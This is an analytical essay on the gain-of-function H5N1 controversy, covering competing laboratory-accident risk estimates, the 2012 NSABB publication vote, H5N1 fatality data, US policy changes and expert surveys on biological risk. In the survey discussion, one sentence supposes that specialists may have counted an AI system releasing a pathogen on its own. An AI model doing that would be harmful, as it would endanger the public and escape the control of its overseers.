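*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, appeared in the same issue and first objected to the statistics. If laboratories go n years without an infection, the true yearly rate might be zero, but it might also be as high as about 3/n. At a yearly rate of p, the chance of seeing no infections in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn reaches 3, so 3/n is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. Fouchier used 1/n. At that rate, laboratories would have no infections in n years 37% of the time, so a clean record is poor evidence that the true rate is below 1/n.

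Dividing 3 by 2,044 laboratory-years gives an upper limit of 0.15%, nearly the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. The absence of viral infections from the US records was therefore compatible with a rate almost as high as theirs. The true limit was even higher, because Fouchier excluded bacterial infections but still counted the years that bacterial laboratories had worked. If, for example, only one laboratory-year in ten had involved viruses at level 3, the limit would be about 1.5%.

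Lipsitch and Inglesby also knew of no evidence that level 3 laboratories have fewer accidents with viruses than with bacteria. Workers in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had caught infections in high-containment laboratories, and most countries recorded such infections poorly.

Fouchier had a more relevant record, a decade of flu transmission studies with no reported infections. By his account, just over a handful of laboratories had done such work with bird flu. If six laboratories had each worked for ten years, those 60 laboratory-years without an infection would put the upper limit on the infection rate at 5% per laboratory per year. His calculation implied one infection in a million years for his own laboratory. Demonstrating a rate that low from experience alone would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection, so his estimate had to depend almost entirely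 on the reductions.

His point that ferrets survived airborne infection had the same statistical problem. Only six had caught the virus that way, so the true fatality rate in ferrets could have been as high as 46%.

### When one lapse defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the reductions together is correct only if each safeguard still works as well as usual in the cases where the others have failed. Several of Fouchier's safeguards depended on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who does not realise that a glove has leaked will go home at the end of her shift without taking the drug or going into quarantine.

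Lipsitch and Inglesby had some evidence that this happens. They quoted an earlier review that found no identifiable direct cause for most laboratory infections, so in many cases people had probably missed the failure. They also cited three incidents at the CDC in 2014, involving anthrax, Ebola and H5N1. Each time, staff wrongly believed that material was harmless or uncontaminated and moved it out of high containment to another laboratory, where the original laboratory's cabinets and vaccines could not protect people.

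In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier said it was unclear how the CDC incidents affected his calculation, since nobody had been infected. Rozell saw this as a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Fouchier wanted data on infections in comparable laboratories, while his critics saw failures of the kind of procedure that his risk reductions assumed would work. The critics have the better case, because although a near miss is weak evidence of how often workers become infected, it does show that trained staff in a good laboratory can lose control of a pathogen without knowing it.

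A calculation that neither side proposed illustrates how much this matters. Suppose 5% of infections go unnoticed, and only Fouchier's factor of 2, for lower transmissibility, applies to them. An unnoticed infection then has a 30% chance of spreading, half the starting figure of 60%. The other 95% of infections keep his figure of 0.003%.

5% × 30% + 95% × 0.003% = about 1.5%

That is 500 times Fouchier's chance of spread. He had credited the vaccine, the drug and quarantine with cutting spread 10,000-fold. But if those measures miss one infection in 20, they cannot cut spread by more than a factor of 20, however well they work on the other 19. The simulation of a laboratory escape that both sides cited put the chance of missing an infection at 5% to 15%, so 5% is not an extreme assumption.

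Even so, the result is only one escape in about 66 million years, because the illustration doesn't change Fouchier's infection rate. That rate has a similar weakness, since the drug also works only if somebody notices the exposure. If 5% of exposures went unnoticed and the drug prevented 80% of the infections that would follow the rest, about a fifth of the remaining infections would come from unnoticed exposures. The drug would make infections much rarer, but quarantine would miss a larger share of those that still occurred.

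Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that reducing the 0.2% for vaccines and prompt treatment counted those protections twice. The laboratories in the CDC records already used them for many of their pathogens, so the 0.2% was largely a rate for protected workers. They also thought that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, with a factor of 5 from the drug and a further factor of 1.7 at most from the vaccine. Some bird flu viruses had no licensed vaccine. They found no data behind the factor of 10 for equipment and training or the factor of 100 for quarantine. They agreed that the estimate should give Rotterdam some credit for its precautions, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

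They also argued that anyone who calculates an extremely small probability should ask how likely it is that the reasoning contains a serious mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly wrong, and that if it is, the real danger is 1 in 100,000 a year. This possibility alone adds 1 in 100 million a year to the estimate, more than 300 times the figure he calculated.

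The factor for lower transmissibility also created a problem for Fouchier. If viruses that adapt to ferrets spread poorly in people, an escape is less dangerous, but the experiments are also a worse guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that three in four such strains were harmless to humans. The risk would then fall only fourfold, while health officials who used the results to pick out dangerous viruses would be wrong at least three times in four. Fouchier argued that ferrets are still useful for learning how airborne spread works, provided that scientists validate the results before applying them to people. This is a fair defence of the basic science, but it gives less support to the claim that the work would help officials spot the next pandemic.

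### Fourteen deaths a year

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought Fouchier's infection rate was far too low, but in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015) he used it to see whether it made the research acceptable. At one infection per million laboratory-years, 30 laboratories working for ten years would have a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. The expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no board that reviews research on human subjects would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year.

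Fouchier replied that far fewer than 30 laboratories did this work and that all of them took rigorous precautions. He had estimated the chance of spread at below 1 in 100,000, and he objected that Klotz had ignored this figure. He also called 140 million deaths an apocalyptic scenario far beyond any recorded flu pandemic. Klotz responded in comments for the NSABB's meeting in May 2015, collected with the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn?* (2015). He explained that he had meant to include laboratories working on viruses like SARS. He also argued that once an infected worker has left the building unnoticed, the laboratory's precautions have failed, and further spread depends on the virus and conditions outside the laboratory.

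The argument about the number of laboratories was beside the point, because it does not affect the toll per laboratory:

1 in a million × 10% × 140 million deaths = 14 deaths per laboratory-year

Replacing the 10% with Fouchier's chance of spread gives 0.0014 expected deaths per year of work, or about one in 700 years. The two men's 10,000-fold disagreement was therefore about what happens after an infection, since they agreed, for the sake of argument, on how often infections occur.

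Klotz's calculation had a flaw that Fouchier did not mention. Klotz was concerned with infections that nobody detects or reports, but the rate he used covered all infections, including those that would send a worker straight into quarantine. If only 5% went unnoticed, and the rest never spread, his estimate of 14 deaths would fall to 0.7. That is still 500 times what Fouchier's figures imply, and many people would think it too high for one laboratory.

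Fouchier accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points. He agreed that his factor of 10 for equipment and training needed more analysis, that the lack of vaccines for some bird flu viruses raised the risk modestly, and that safety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not publish a revised estimate that accounted for these points.

### The official assessment

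The US government wanted an independent answer. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the National Institutes of Health gave a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland group that analyses life sciences policy. The study took eight months. Rocco Casagrande, who led it, told the NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) that it was comparative. His team measured how much riskier it was to work with altered pathogens than with natural ones. Such an assessment can rank experiments by risk without establishing how dangerous any of them is.

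*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the draft of that report. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. It therefore assumed that three had gone unreported, and calculated that the laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year. In Gryphon's models, an infection had a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak, and that outbreak had a 20% chance of going global, so each infection had a 0.4% chance of causing a pandemic. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.4% gives one pandemic in about 1,700 years. But the three infections were a guess. If the true number was one, the result would be one pandemic in 5,000 years, and if it was ten, one in 500.

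Klotz doubted that 100 laboratories had gone 20 years without an infection. A worker with mild seasonal flu might not notice it, or might assume she had caught it from her children. He also warned that long intervals can make research sound safer than it is. A pandemic that kills 20 million people once in 10,000 years amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths can also mislead. As Rozell pointed out, a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths has the same expected toll as a 99.9% chance of one death, though few people would treat the two alike.

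The best-known absolute figure appears in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). The paper cites Gryphon's report for an annual chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in US research of this kind starts a pandemic. It doubles that range to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens in other countries, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

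Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 0.01% to 0.1% was for a single laboratory, while Gryphon's similar range was for the whole country. If ten US laboratories shared Gryphon's risk equally, each would account for 0.0002% to 0.01%, and the top of that range is the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Lipsitch had asked the NSABB to prevent this sort of confusion by choosing one unit, such as the laboratory-year. He noted that two laboratories working for three years carry six times the risk of one laboratory working for one year.

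Klotz also used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk from a single laboratory working on airborne bird flu. He started with three infections per 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.15% per year, and multiplied that by 0.03 for the stricter containment of a SARS laboratory and by 0.4% for the chance of a pandemic. The result is about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, which is 6,000 times Fouchier's highest figure and roughly 1/550 of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest.

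The outside group's estimate falls in the middle, but it may not be more accurate, because it still depends on three infections that Gryphon assumed. Klotz himself thought the 0.4% was probably 50 times too low, because an infected researcher can start a pandemic without first causing a separate local outbreak.

Gryphon staff members Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that missing data had forced them to report relative risk when the government had asked for absolute risk. So the range of 0.002% to 0.1% is better read as the result of a set of assumptions than as a measured accident rate.

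They were more confident that human error mattered most. In their scenarios, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source of error rates from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, and took most of their figures from aerospace and nuclear power. More calculation could not make up for the missing data. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and no full count of its high-containment laboratories.

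### What Fouchier knew about his own laboratory

Fouchier had information that his critics lacked. His staff's antibody levels against H5N1 averaged 987, and specialists generally accept 40 as protective against seasonal flu. His team checked whether the viruses it studied responded to the drug, and American and Dutch inspectors visited the laboratory. A national average reflects none of this. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices*, by an international group of experts, supports his view that such precautions matter. It credits vaccination and similar protection with keeping most laboratory infections mild, though it warns of higher risks with new pathogens. He was probably right that 0.2% a year was too high for his Rotterdam laboratory.

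Fouchier knew much less about how often people failed to follow the precautions. A laboratory's own records cannot include the exposures that nobody noticed, and those matter most. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) explains that workers with undetected or unreported infections carry the pathogen home. Fouchier could describe every layer of protection in detail, and each one gave him a reason to divide his estimate of the risk again. Someone who knew the laboratory less well would have had fewer numbers to multiply, and might have found it easier to ask what could make several layers fail at once.

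His estimate also applied only to laboratories like his. He said that others should resume the work only under comparable conditions, but Lipsitch and Inglesby expected the prestige of the research to attract less experienced teams, some in countries with weaker rules.

The critics' average, by contrast, ignored differences between laboratories. It was based on four non-viral infections in other laboratories, which are weak evidence about the risk at a flu laboratory with airtight cabinets. A funder who applied the 0.2% average to every applicant would have no reason to prefer the safer ones.

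## Which of the H5N1 disagreements were settled, and how?

Evidence settled only a couple of points in the H5N1 dispute, both about ferrets. Much of the dispute ended with officials making a decision while the factual question behind it stayed open. For example, Fouchier and his critics never agreed on the chance of an accident, but the US government still had to decide whether to pay for the research.

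| Question | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Could H5N1 become able to spread through the air between mammals? | Settled for ferrets | The two experiments showed it |
| Did ferrets that caught the virus through the air die? | Settled for the few animals tested | Fouchier clarified his data |
| Would the details soon help an attacker? | Open | NSABB members read the same data differently |
| Should the journals print the details? | Ended by decision | The NSABB voted and the government agreed |
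| Should the experiments continue? | Decided several times | Governments and researchers kept changing the rules |
| How likely is an accident to start a pandemic? | Open | Records of infections are too sparse |
| Has the work improved surveillance or vaccines? | Open | The two sides apply different tests |
| What share of infected people does H5N1 kill? | Open | Nobody knows how many mild cases doctors missed |

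### The ferrets that survived

For months, many people believed Fouchier's virus killed every ferret it infected. ABC News reported in February 2012 that it had killed all 40 animals exposed to it. In CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012), Fauci said most participants at the World Health Organization's February meeting in Geneva had also thought all the infected ferrets died.

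Fouchier corrected this at a public panel in Washington on 29 February, which Cohen (2012) describes in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*. In one test the virus had spread through the air to three of four ferrets in neighbouring cages. None of the ferrets infected through the air became severely ill, although very high doses placed directly in the lungs did kill. Fouchier also said that the virus spread less well than seasonal flu. In Malta he had said the two spread equally well, and he did not respond when *Science* asked about the discrepancy. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, later reviewed Fouchier's public statements and called them miscommunication in *Science versus Spin* (2012).

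Little of this was new data. Fauci told *Science* that the main aim had been "a clear understanding of the old data". Fouchier conceded in April that his first manuscript had included the information about lethality but could have presented it more clearly. Yong (2012) writes in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* that Fouchier had not felt free to correct the public story while the journal and then the NSABB were reviewing his paper.

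The clarification ended the argument about what had happened to the ferrets, but at first it changed few minds on the board. All seven members *Science* contacted said their views had not changed. Casadevall still worried that the virus might mix with other strains, with unpredictable results.

### A vote without the middle option

The Geneva meeting of 16 and 17 February probably did as much to change the outcome as the ferret data, because it undermined the NSABB's proposed compromise. The participants agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the withheld details only with approved scientists. Keim and Fauci did not support the group's call to publish both papers in full after a delay, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Sandman thought the group leaned against restrictions because so many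 of its members were scientists and because the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share flu viruses.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised manuscripts in silence for two hours and then heard from both teams. Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws meant selective sharing of the details could not start any time soon. The members realised that their only remaining options were to recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all.

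The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought neither manuscript would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's manuscript would, and that his virus seemed as harmful as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted that health officials could use the results soon, and warned that officials who looked too hard for these particular mutations might miss others that mattered more in nature.

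The ferret data could support either view of how deadly the altered viruses were. Airborne infection had not killed the animals, but high doses in the lungs had. Relman, who voted against publication, said he had seen nothing to convince him that the altered viruses were less virulent than the parent strain.

Some members may have changed their votes without changing their beliefs about the virus. A member who preferred partial publication to full publication, and full publication to suppression, would have voted for partial publication in 2011 and for full publication in March 2012 if partial publication was no longer an option. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Keim, who would not reveal his own vote, said that even the 12 who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

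The board also heard confidential information about the virus's spread in nature, and during the meeting the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to review risky pathogen research they funded. Keim said the policy affected his view of the papers because he had always worried most about the next experiment.

Too few board members disclosed their votes to show whether training affected how members voted. Osterholm (an epidemiologist), Relman (a microbiologist) and Ehrlich (a judge) opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Imperiale, a virologist, favoured publishing both papers. He admitted thinking that a vote against publication might offend the NIH, which funds many board members' research, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

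### Osterholm's letter

Osterholm soon wrote to the NIH to complain about the March meeting, and the letter leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises it, though Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News. He believed officials had designed the agenda to produce the result they got, though not from any sinister motive. He objected that the experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat did the same kind of research themselves. He also complained that nobody from the front line of H5N1 surveillance had been there to test the claim that the details would help, and that nobody had presented data on vaccines. He called the classified security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard, partly because it left out the risk that irresponsible scientists might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

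CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom Osterholm had written, rejected his charge point by point. She wrote that her office had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from him, and that officials from the agriculture department and the WHO had represented people who monitor the virus. She added that the NSABB's members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and that many of them had found the briefing thorough.

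Patterson showed that Osterholm had missed chances to object. She was less convincing about the outside experts' stake in the answer, which mattered because the vote depended largely on how soon someone could misuse the work. Relman also found the process unbalanced and said he had too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Nobody can know whether different speakers would have changed the result, but three switched votes would have produced a tie.

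In April, Collins and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice, The Scientist reported. The argument over whether to release the two papers ended once both were in print, because nobody could take the details back. Flu researchers ended their moratorium in January 2013.

### Accidents and benefits

More counts of accidents have appeared since Fouchier's exchange with Lipsitch and Inglesby, but they have not closed the gap between the estimates. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* cites a tally of more than 300 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, in the first two decades of this century. The tally does not give an infection rate, because that also requires the number of laboratories and the hours people worked in them. It also doesn't show whether either altered flu virus would spread between people, which Troy Sutton, a virologist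 at Pennsylvania State University who works with ferrets, called "the million-dollar question".

Covid-19 did not settle the matter either, because nobody has established how it began. In 2020 Imperiale and Casadevall conceded one point to the critics, that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* quotes the passage. The concession is about how much damage an escape could do, not how often escapes happen.

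Defenders of the two studies now claim a more specific benefit than they did in 2012. Sutton told Undark that researchers check new H5N1 viruses for the kinds of change the studies identified, and that viruses with those changes get priority for vaccine development and risk assessment. Lipsitch replied that viruses may evolve differently in nature, and that the studies provided nothing new for countermeasures.

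He had an example from another flu virus, described in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. Virologists had found that a mutation crippled a common strain in the laboratory. As the strain evolved in nature, the same mutation became an advantage, and a drug-resistant virus carrying it spread around the world. This one case shows that laboratory results can mislead, but not how often they do.

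Sutton and Lipsitch could both be right about the facts. Sutton's evidence is that people use the results, while Lipsitch asks whether anyone is better protected because of them. Lipsitch's question is the better test for a dangerous experiment, but answering it requires a record of decisions that officials would have made differently without the results, and neither man offered one. Kawaoka did say his work had shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. But a government could stockpile vaccine as a precaution, as Imperiale has suggested, without knowing which mutations to look for.

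### How deadly is H5N1?

At the Washington panel, Fouchier agreed with Palese that the recorded fatality rate of 59% was too high. He added that ferrets that had already had seasonal flu did not become severely ill with H5N1, so most people would probably have some protection too. Osterholm told *Science* that no data beyond that animal model supported the claim and that plenty of real-life evidence contradicted it.

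Blood surveys look for antibodies left by past infections, so in principle they can find the mild cases, but small errors matter a lot when few people have had the virus. If a test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of people who have never had H5N1, a survey of 10,000 such people would show 100 infections that never happened. An error of that size could account for half or all of the infections in Palese's estimate of 1% to 2% of exposed people.

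The number of exposed people is just as uncertain. If 100,000 people were exposed and 1% of them caught the virus, there were 1,000 infections, and the 344 recorded deaths give a fatality rate of 34%. If ten million were exposed, the rate is 0.3%. Doctors may also have missed some deaths, which would raise the rate.

The recorded fatality rate has since fallen. Undark reports that the WHO had counted 939 cases by November 2024, nearly half of them fatal. Of these, 583 cases and 344 deaths had been recorded by early 2012, which leaves 356 later cases and at most 125 later deaths, a rate of at most about 35%. Milder strains, better treatment and more testing of people who were not very ill could each explain the fall.

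The virus spread to dairy cattle in the United States in 2024, and at least 71 people there have since had confirmed infections, according to *Infection and transmission dynamics of bovine and human influenza A H5N1 viruses* (Nooruzzaman, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026). Many were farm workers, and most had mild illness. These cases show that H5N1 can infect people without making them seriously ill, as Palese said. But they cannot show that he was right about the patients of 2003 to 2011, who had caught different strains.

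Even closely related H5N1 viruses can behave differently. Nooruzzaman and colleagues compared a virus from cattle with two from people, all of the same genotype. All three made mice and hamsters ill, but the cattle virus infected a wider range of tissues. Figures for "bird flu" in general combine viruses that are even less closely related. *Immunological and virological questions for H5N1 pandemic emergence* notes that the first known human case of H5N5, a different subtype, occurred in Washington state in November 2025.

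The recent cases do not show how close H5N1 is to causing a pandemic either. Sutton saw its spread to foxes, minks and seals as a sign that it had become somewhat more transmissible in those species. That fits the 2012 finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but in the hamster experiments the recent viruses had only a limited ability to spread by contact.

### From the funding pause to the executive order

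After the accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS while it assessed the risks and benefits. The pause also held up some projects that officials later judged low-risk.

The funding pause ended in 2017, when the health department introduced a new review. A committee in the department would assess any project that a funding agency thought could be expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent, but the agency kept the final decision. According to The New Atlantis, two suspended projects resumed. The committee approved a third with changes, but the funding went to a safer approach instead.

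Critics thought the rules covered too little. Neither the pause nor the 2017 review applied to coronavirus research that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance carried out with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some researchers thought they covered too much. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied in February 2022 for funding to study existing mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19. The committee turned the project down 29 months later, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

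The NSABB recommended broader rules in 2023, and the Biden administration adopted a new policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, just before it was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. His executive order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was ready. Sixteen months later, the physician Céline Gounder was still asking why the government had not restricted such work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted the federal rules for risky research among the gaps in US protection.

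Congress has considered going further. In September 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to give an independent board, appointed by the president, a veto over federally funded research of this kind. The bioethicist Nicholas Evans, who wrote the first draft of the Cambridge Working Group's call for caution in 2014, feared that the board would invite political interference. He wanted his side and Scientists for Science to oppose the bill together.

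### Whose decision was it?

Anthony Mills, a science policy scholar, argues in The New Atlantis that the question was always political. He thinks specialists can estimate a risk, but how much risk the public should bear for the sake of knowledge is a moral choice. In his view, years of argument over risk-benefit analysis obscured this. Virologists made their case in journals and government committees and hardly ever to the public. They had little public support when Covid-19 brought the subject into national politics.

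Many virologists think the public argument has been badly misinformed. In January 2023, more than 100 of them signed a commentary, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), in which they blamed a small but vocal group for confusing laboratory safety with the origin of Covid-19. They pointed out that gain-of-function methods have also produced vaccines and cancer treatments, and that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. They wrote that Congress should oversee decisions about such research, but that scientists with the relevant expertise should make them.

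A 2017 incident is evidence that misunderstanding does harm. Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. University biosafety officers thought they were a strictly regulated kind and brought the police to confiscate them, and the FBI called her. She says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous, while the university says it followed the proper procedures.

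A case like this is a good reason to have virologists define which experiments a rule covers, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how many expected deaths are acceptable. Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024), in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, argue that deciding what is acceptable also requires statistics, ethics and knowledge of security, which virologists typically lack. They add that people in poorer countries should have a say, because they would suffer most in a pandemic and might wait years for any resulting vaccine. Some virologists also depend on funding for this research. Most do not, and Eyal and his colleagues think these virologists lose public trust by defending work that only a few laboratories do.

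Some virologists have accepted part of their critics' case. In *Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science* (2022), Imperiale, Casadevall and colleagues reject the idea that their field ignores risk, but they accept that society should tolerate less risk from experiments of mainly academic interest. They also urge virologists to explain the benefits of their work to the public without condescension.

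Mills is right that no calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable, but he goes too far when he says that governing this research was never a technical problem. Whatever their values, hardly anyone would oppose the research if an infection would spread from a laboratory only once in 33 billion years, as Fouchier calculated, and hardly anyone would allow it if each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of starting a pandemic that killed millions. Voters and legislators can choose a limit between those extremes, but they still need to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

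Keim suspected that in 2012 the NSABB would have voted against the papers, even with the new evidence, if they had come back unrevised. If he was right, a clearer account of what happened to the ferrets helped decide whether the work was published.

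## Does a person's training predict their estimate of biological risk?

In the H5N1 dispute, flu virologists were mostly less worried than epidemiologists and biosecurity experts, but the public record covers only people who chose to speak. Surveys that ask people from several fields the same question are a fairer test, though the two most direct ones seem to conflict. In the 2015 survey, experts with a background in biology gave lower estimates of the risk than their colleagues did. In the 2022 survey, specialists in biological risk mostly gave higher estimates than generalists.

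The most likely reason for the difference is that the two surveys compared different kinds of people. The 2015 survey compared experts who had studied biology with experts who had not. Of the 14 specialists in the 2022 survey, six worked on health security and only four came from a branch of biology or bioengineering. Studying biology and studying biological threats may well have opposite effects on a person's estimate of the risk.

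### From 1% to 100%

Boddie and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and can then change their own. According to Ars Technica's account of the survey, reposted as *Risk* (2015), the 59 participants included past and present US officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds ranging from biology and medicine to national security. They estimated the chance that a large biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%.

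A threshold of 100 people affected is low enough to include a 1984 attack in which a religious group in Oregon gave more than 700 people food poisoning and killed nobody. The average of 57.5% is therefore weak evidence about the chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the outcome used in the 2025 surveys.

Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers, then in their fifties and sixties, gave higher estimates than younger people. With only 59 participants, the two patterns are hard to separate. If the biologists were younger than the security officials, for example, some of the apparent effect of training would be due to age.

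The ten years ended in 2025 without a publicly confirmed attack of that size. The participants had thought a covert attack more likely than an open one by a state, so an unrecognised attack remains possible. If none occurred, the low estimates look a little better, but only an estimate of 100% is ruled out. An estimate of 1% implied a 99% chance of no attack and an estimate of 57.5% implied a 42.5% chance, so someone who found the two equally credible in 2015 should now put about 70% on the lower one.

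An earlier forecast also looks too high. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009) reports that a US commission said in 2008 that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, and were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Terrorists carried out no mass-casualty attack with either by that date. Two high forecasts, each followed by a period without such an attack, are some evidence that American security experts overestimated how often these attacks happen. This counts in favour of the biologists of 2015, but it doesn't show whether AI will change the rate.

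### Fourteen specialists and 89 superforecasters

The participants in the 2022 tournament were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. The table compares the superforecasters with the 14 specialists in biological risk, using medians from Williams. The figures for attacks are the sums of the medians for states and for other groups.

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
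|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Other pathogen kills at least 10% by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
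| Number of laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000 by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Number of attacks that kill over 1,000 by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Number of attacks that kill over 100,000 by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

The specialists were far more worried than the superforecasters about extinction, moderately more worried about an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity, and slightly less worried about laboratory escapes. They also expected fewer very large attacks.

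That last answer is hard to reconcile with the specialists' other answers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by 2050 was 8%. Such a pathogen would be released either in an attack or by accident. If the specialists expected no attacks with even 100,000 deaths, nearly all of the 8% would have to come from accidents, yet they were no more worried about accidents than the superforecasters were.

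Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. Alternatively, the specialists may have considered a risk the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. Another possible explanation is that some people gave the most likely number of attacks, which can be zero even for someone who sees a 10% chance of one. Whichever explanation is right, the specialists would have appeared less worried than the generalists if the survey had asked only about large attacks.

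In Clancy's figures, the specialists' median risk estimate for an engineered pathogen by 2050 was 8%, and the superforecasters' was 1.5%. Extending the period to 2100 raised the specialists' median by 2.25 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 2.5. The whole gap therefore comes from the years before 2050. So the two groups may disagree more about how soon biology will become dangerous than about how dangerous it can become.

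The hundredfold gap on extinction deserves less weight than its size suggests, because people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a separate survey in which the institute asked the public about extinction risk. Estimates were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much weaker effect could lower an estimate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%.

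### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Finally, they saw other teams' work. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Clancy says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

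Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them soon. As evidence for the second explanation, the researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

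Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. He also recalled that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. These complaints don't rule out stubbornness, but they mean the tournament was a poor test of whether specialists and generalists can persuade each other.

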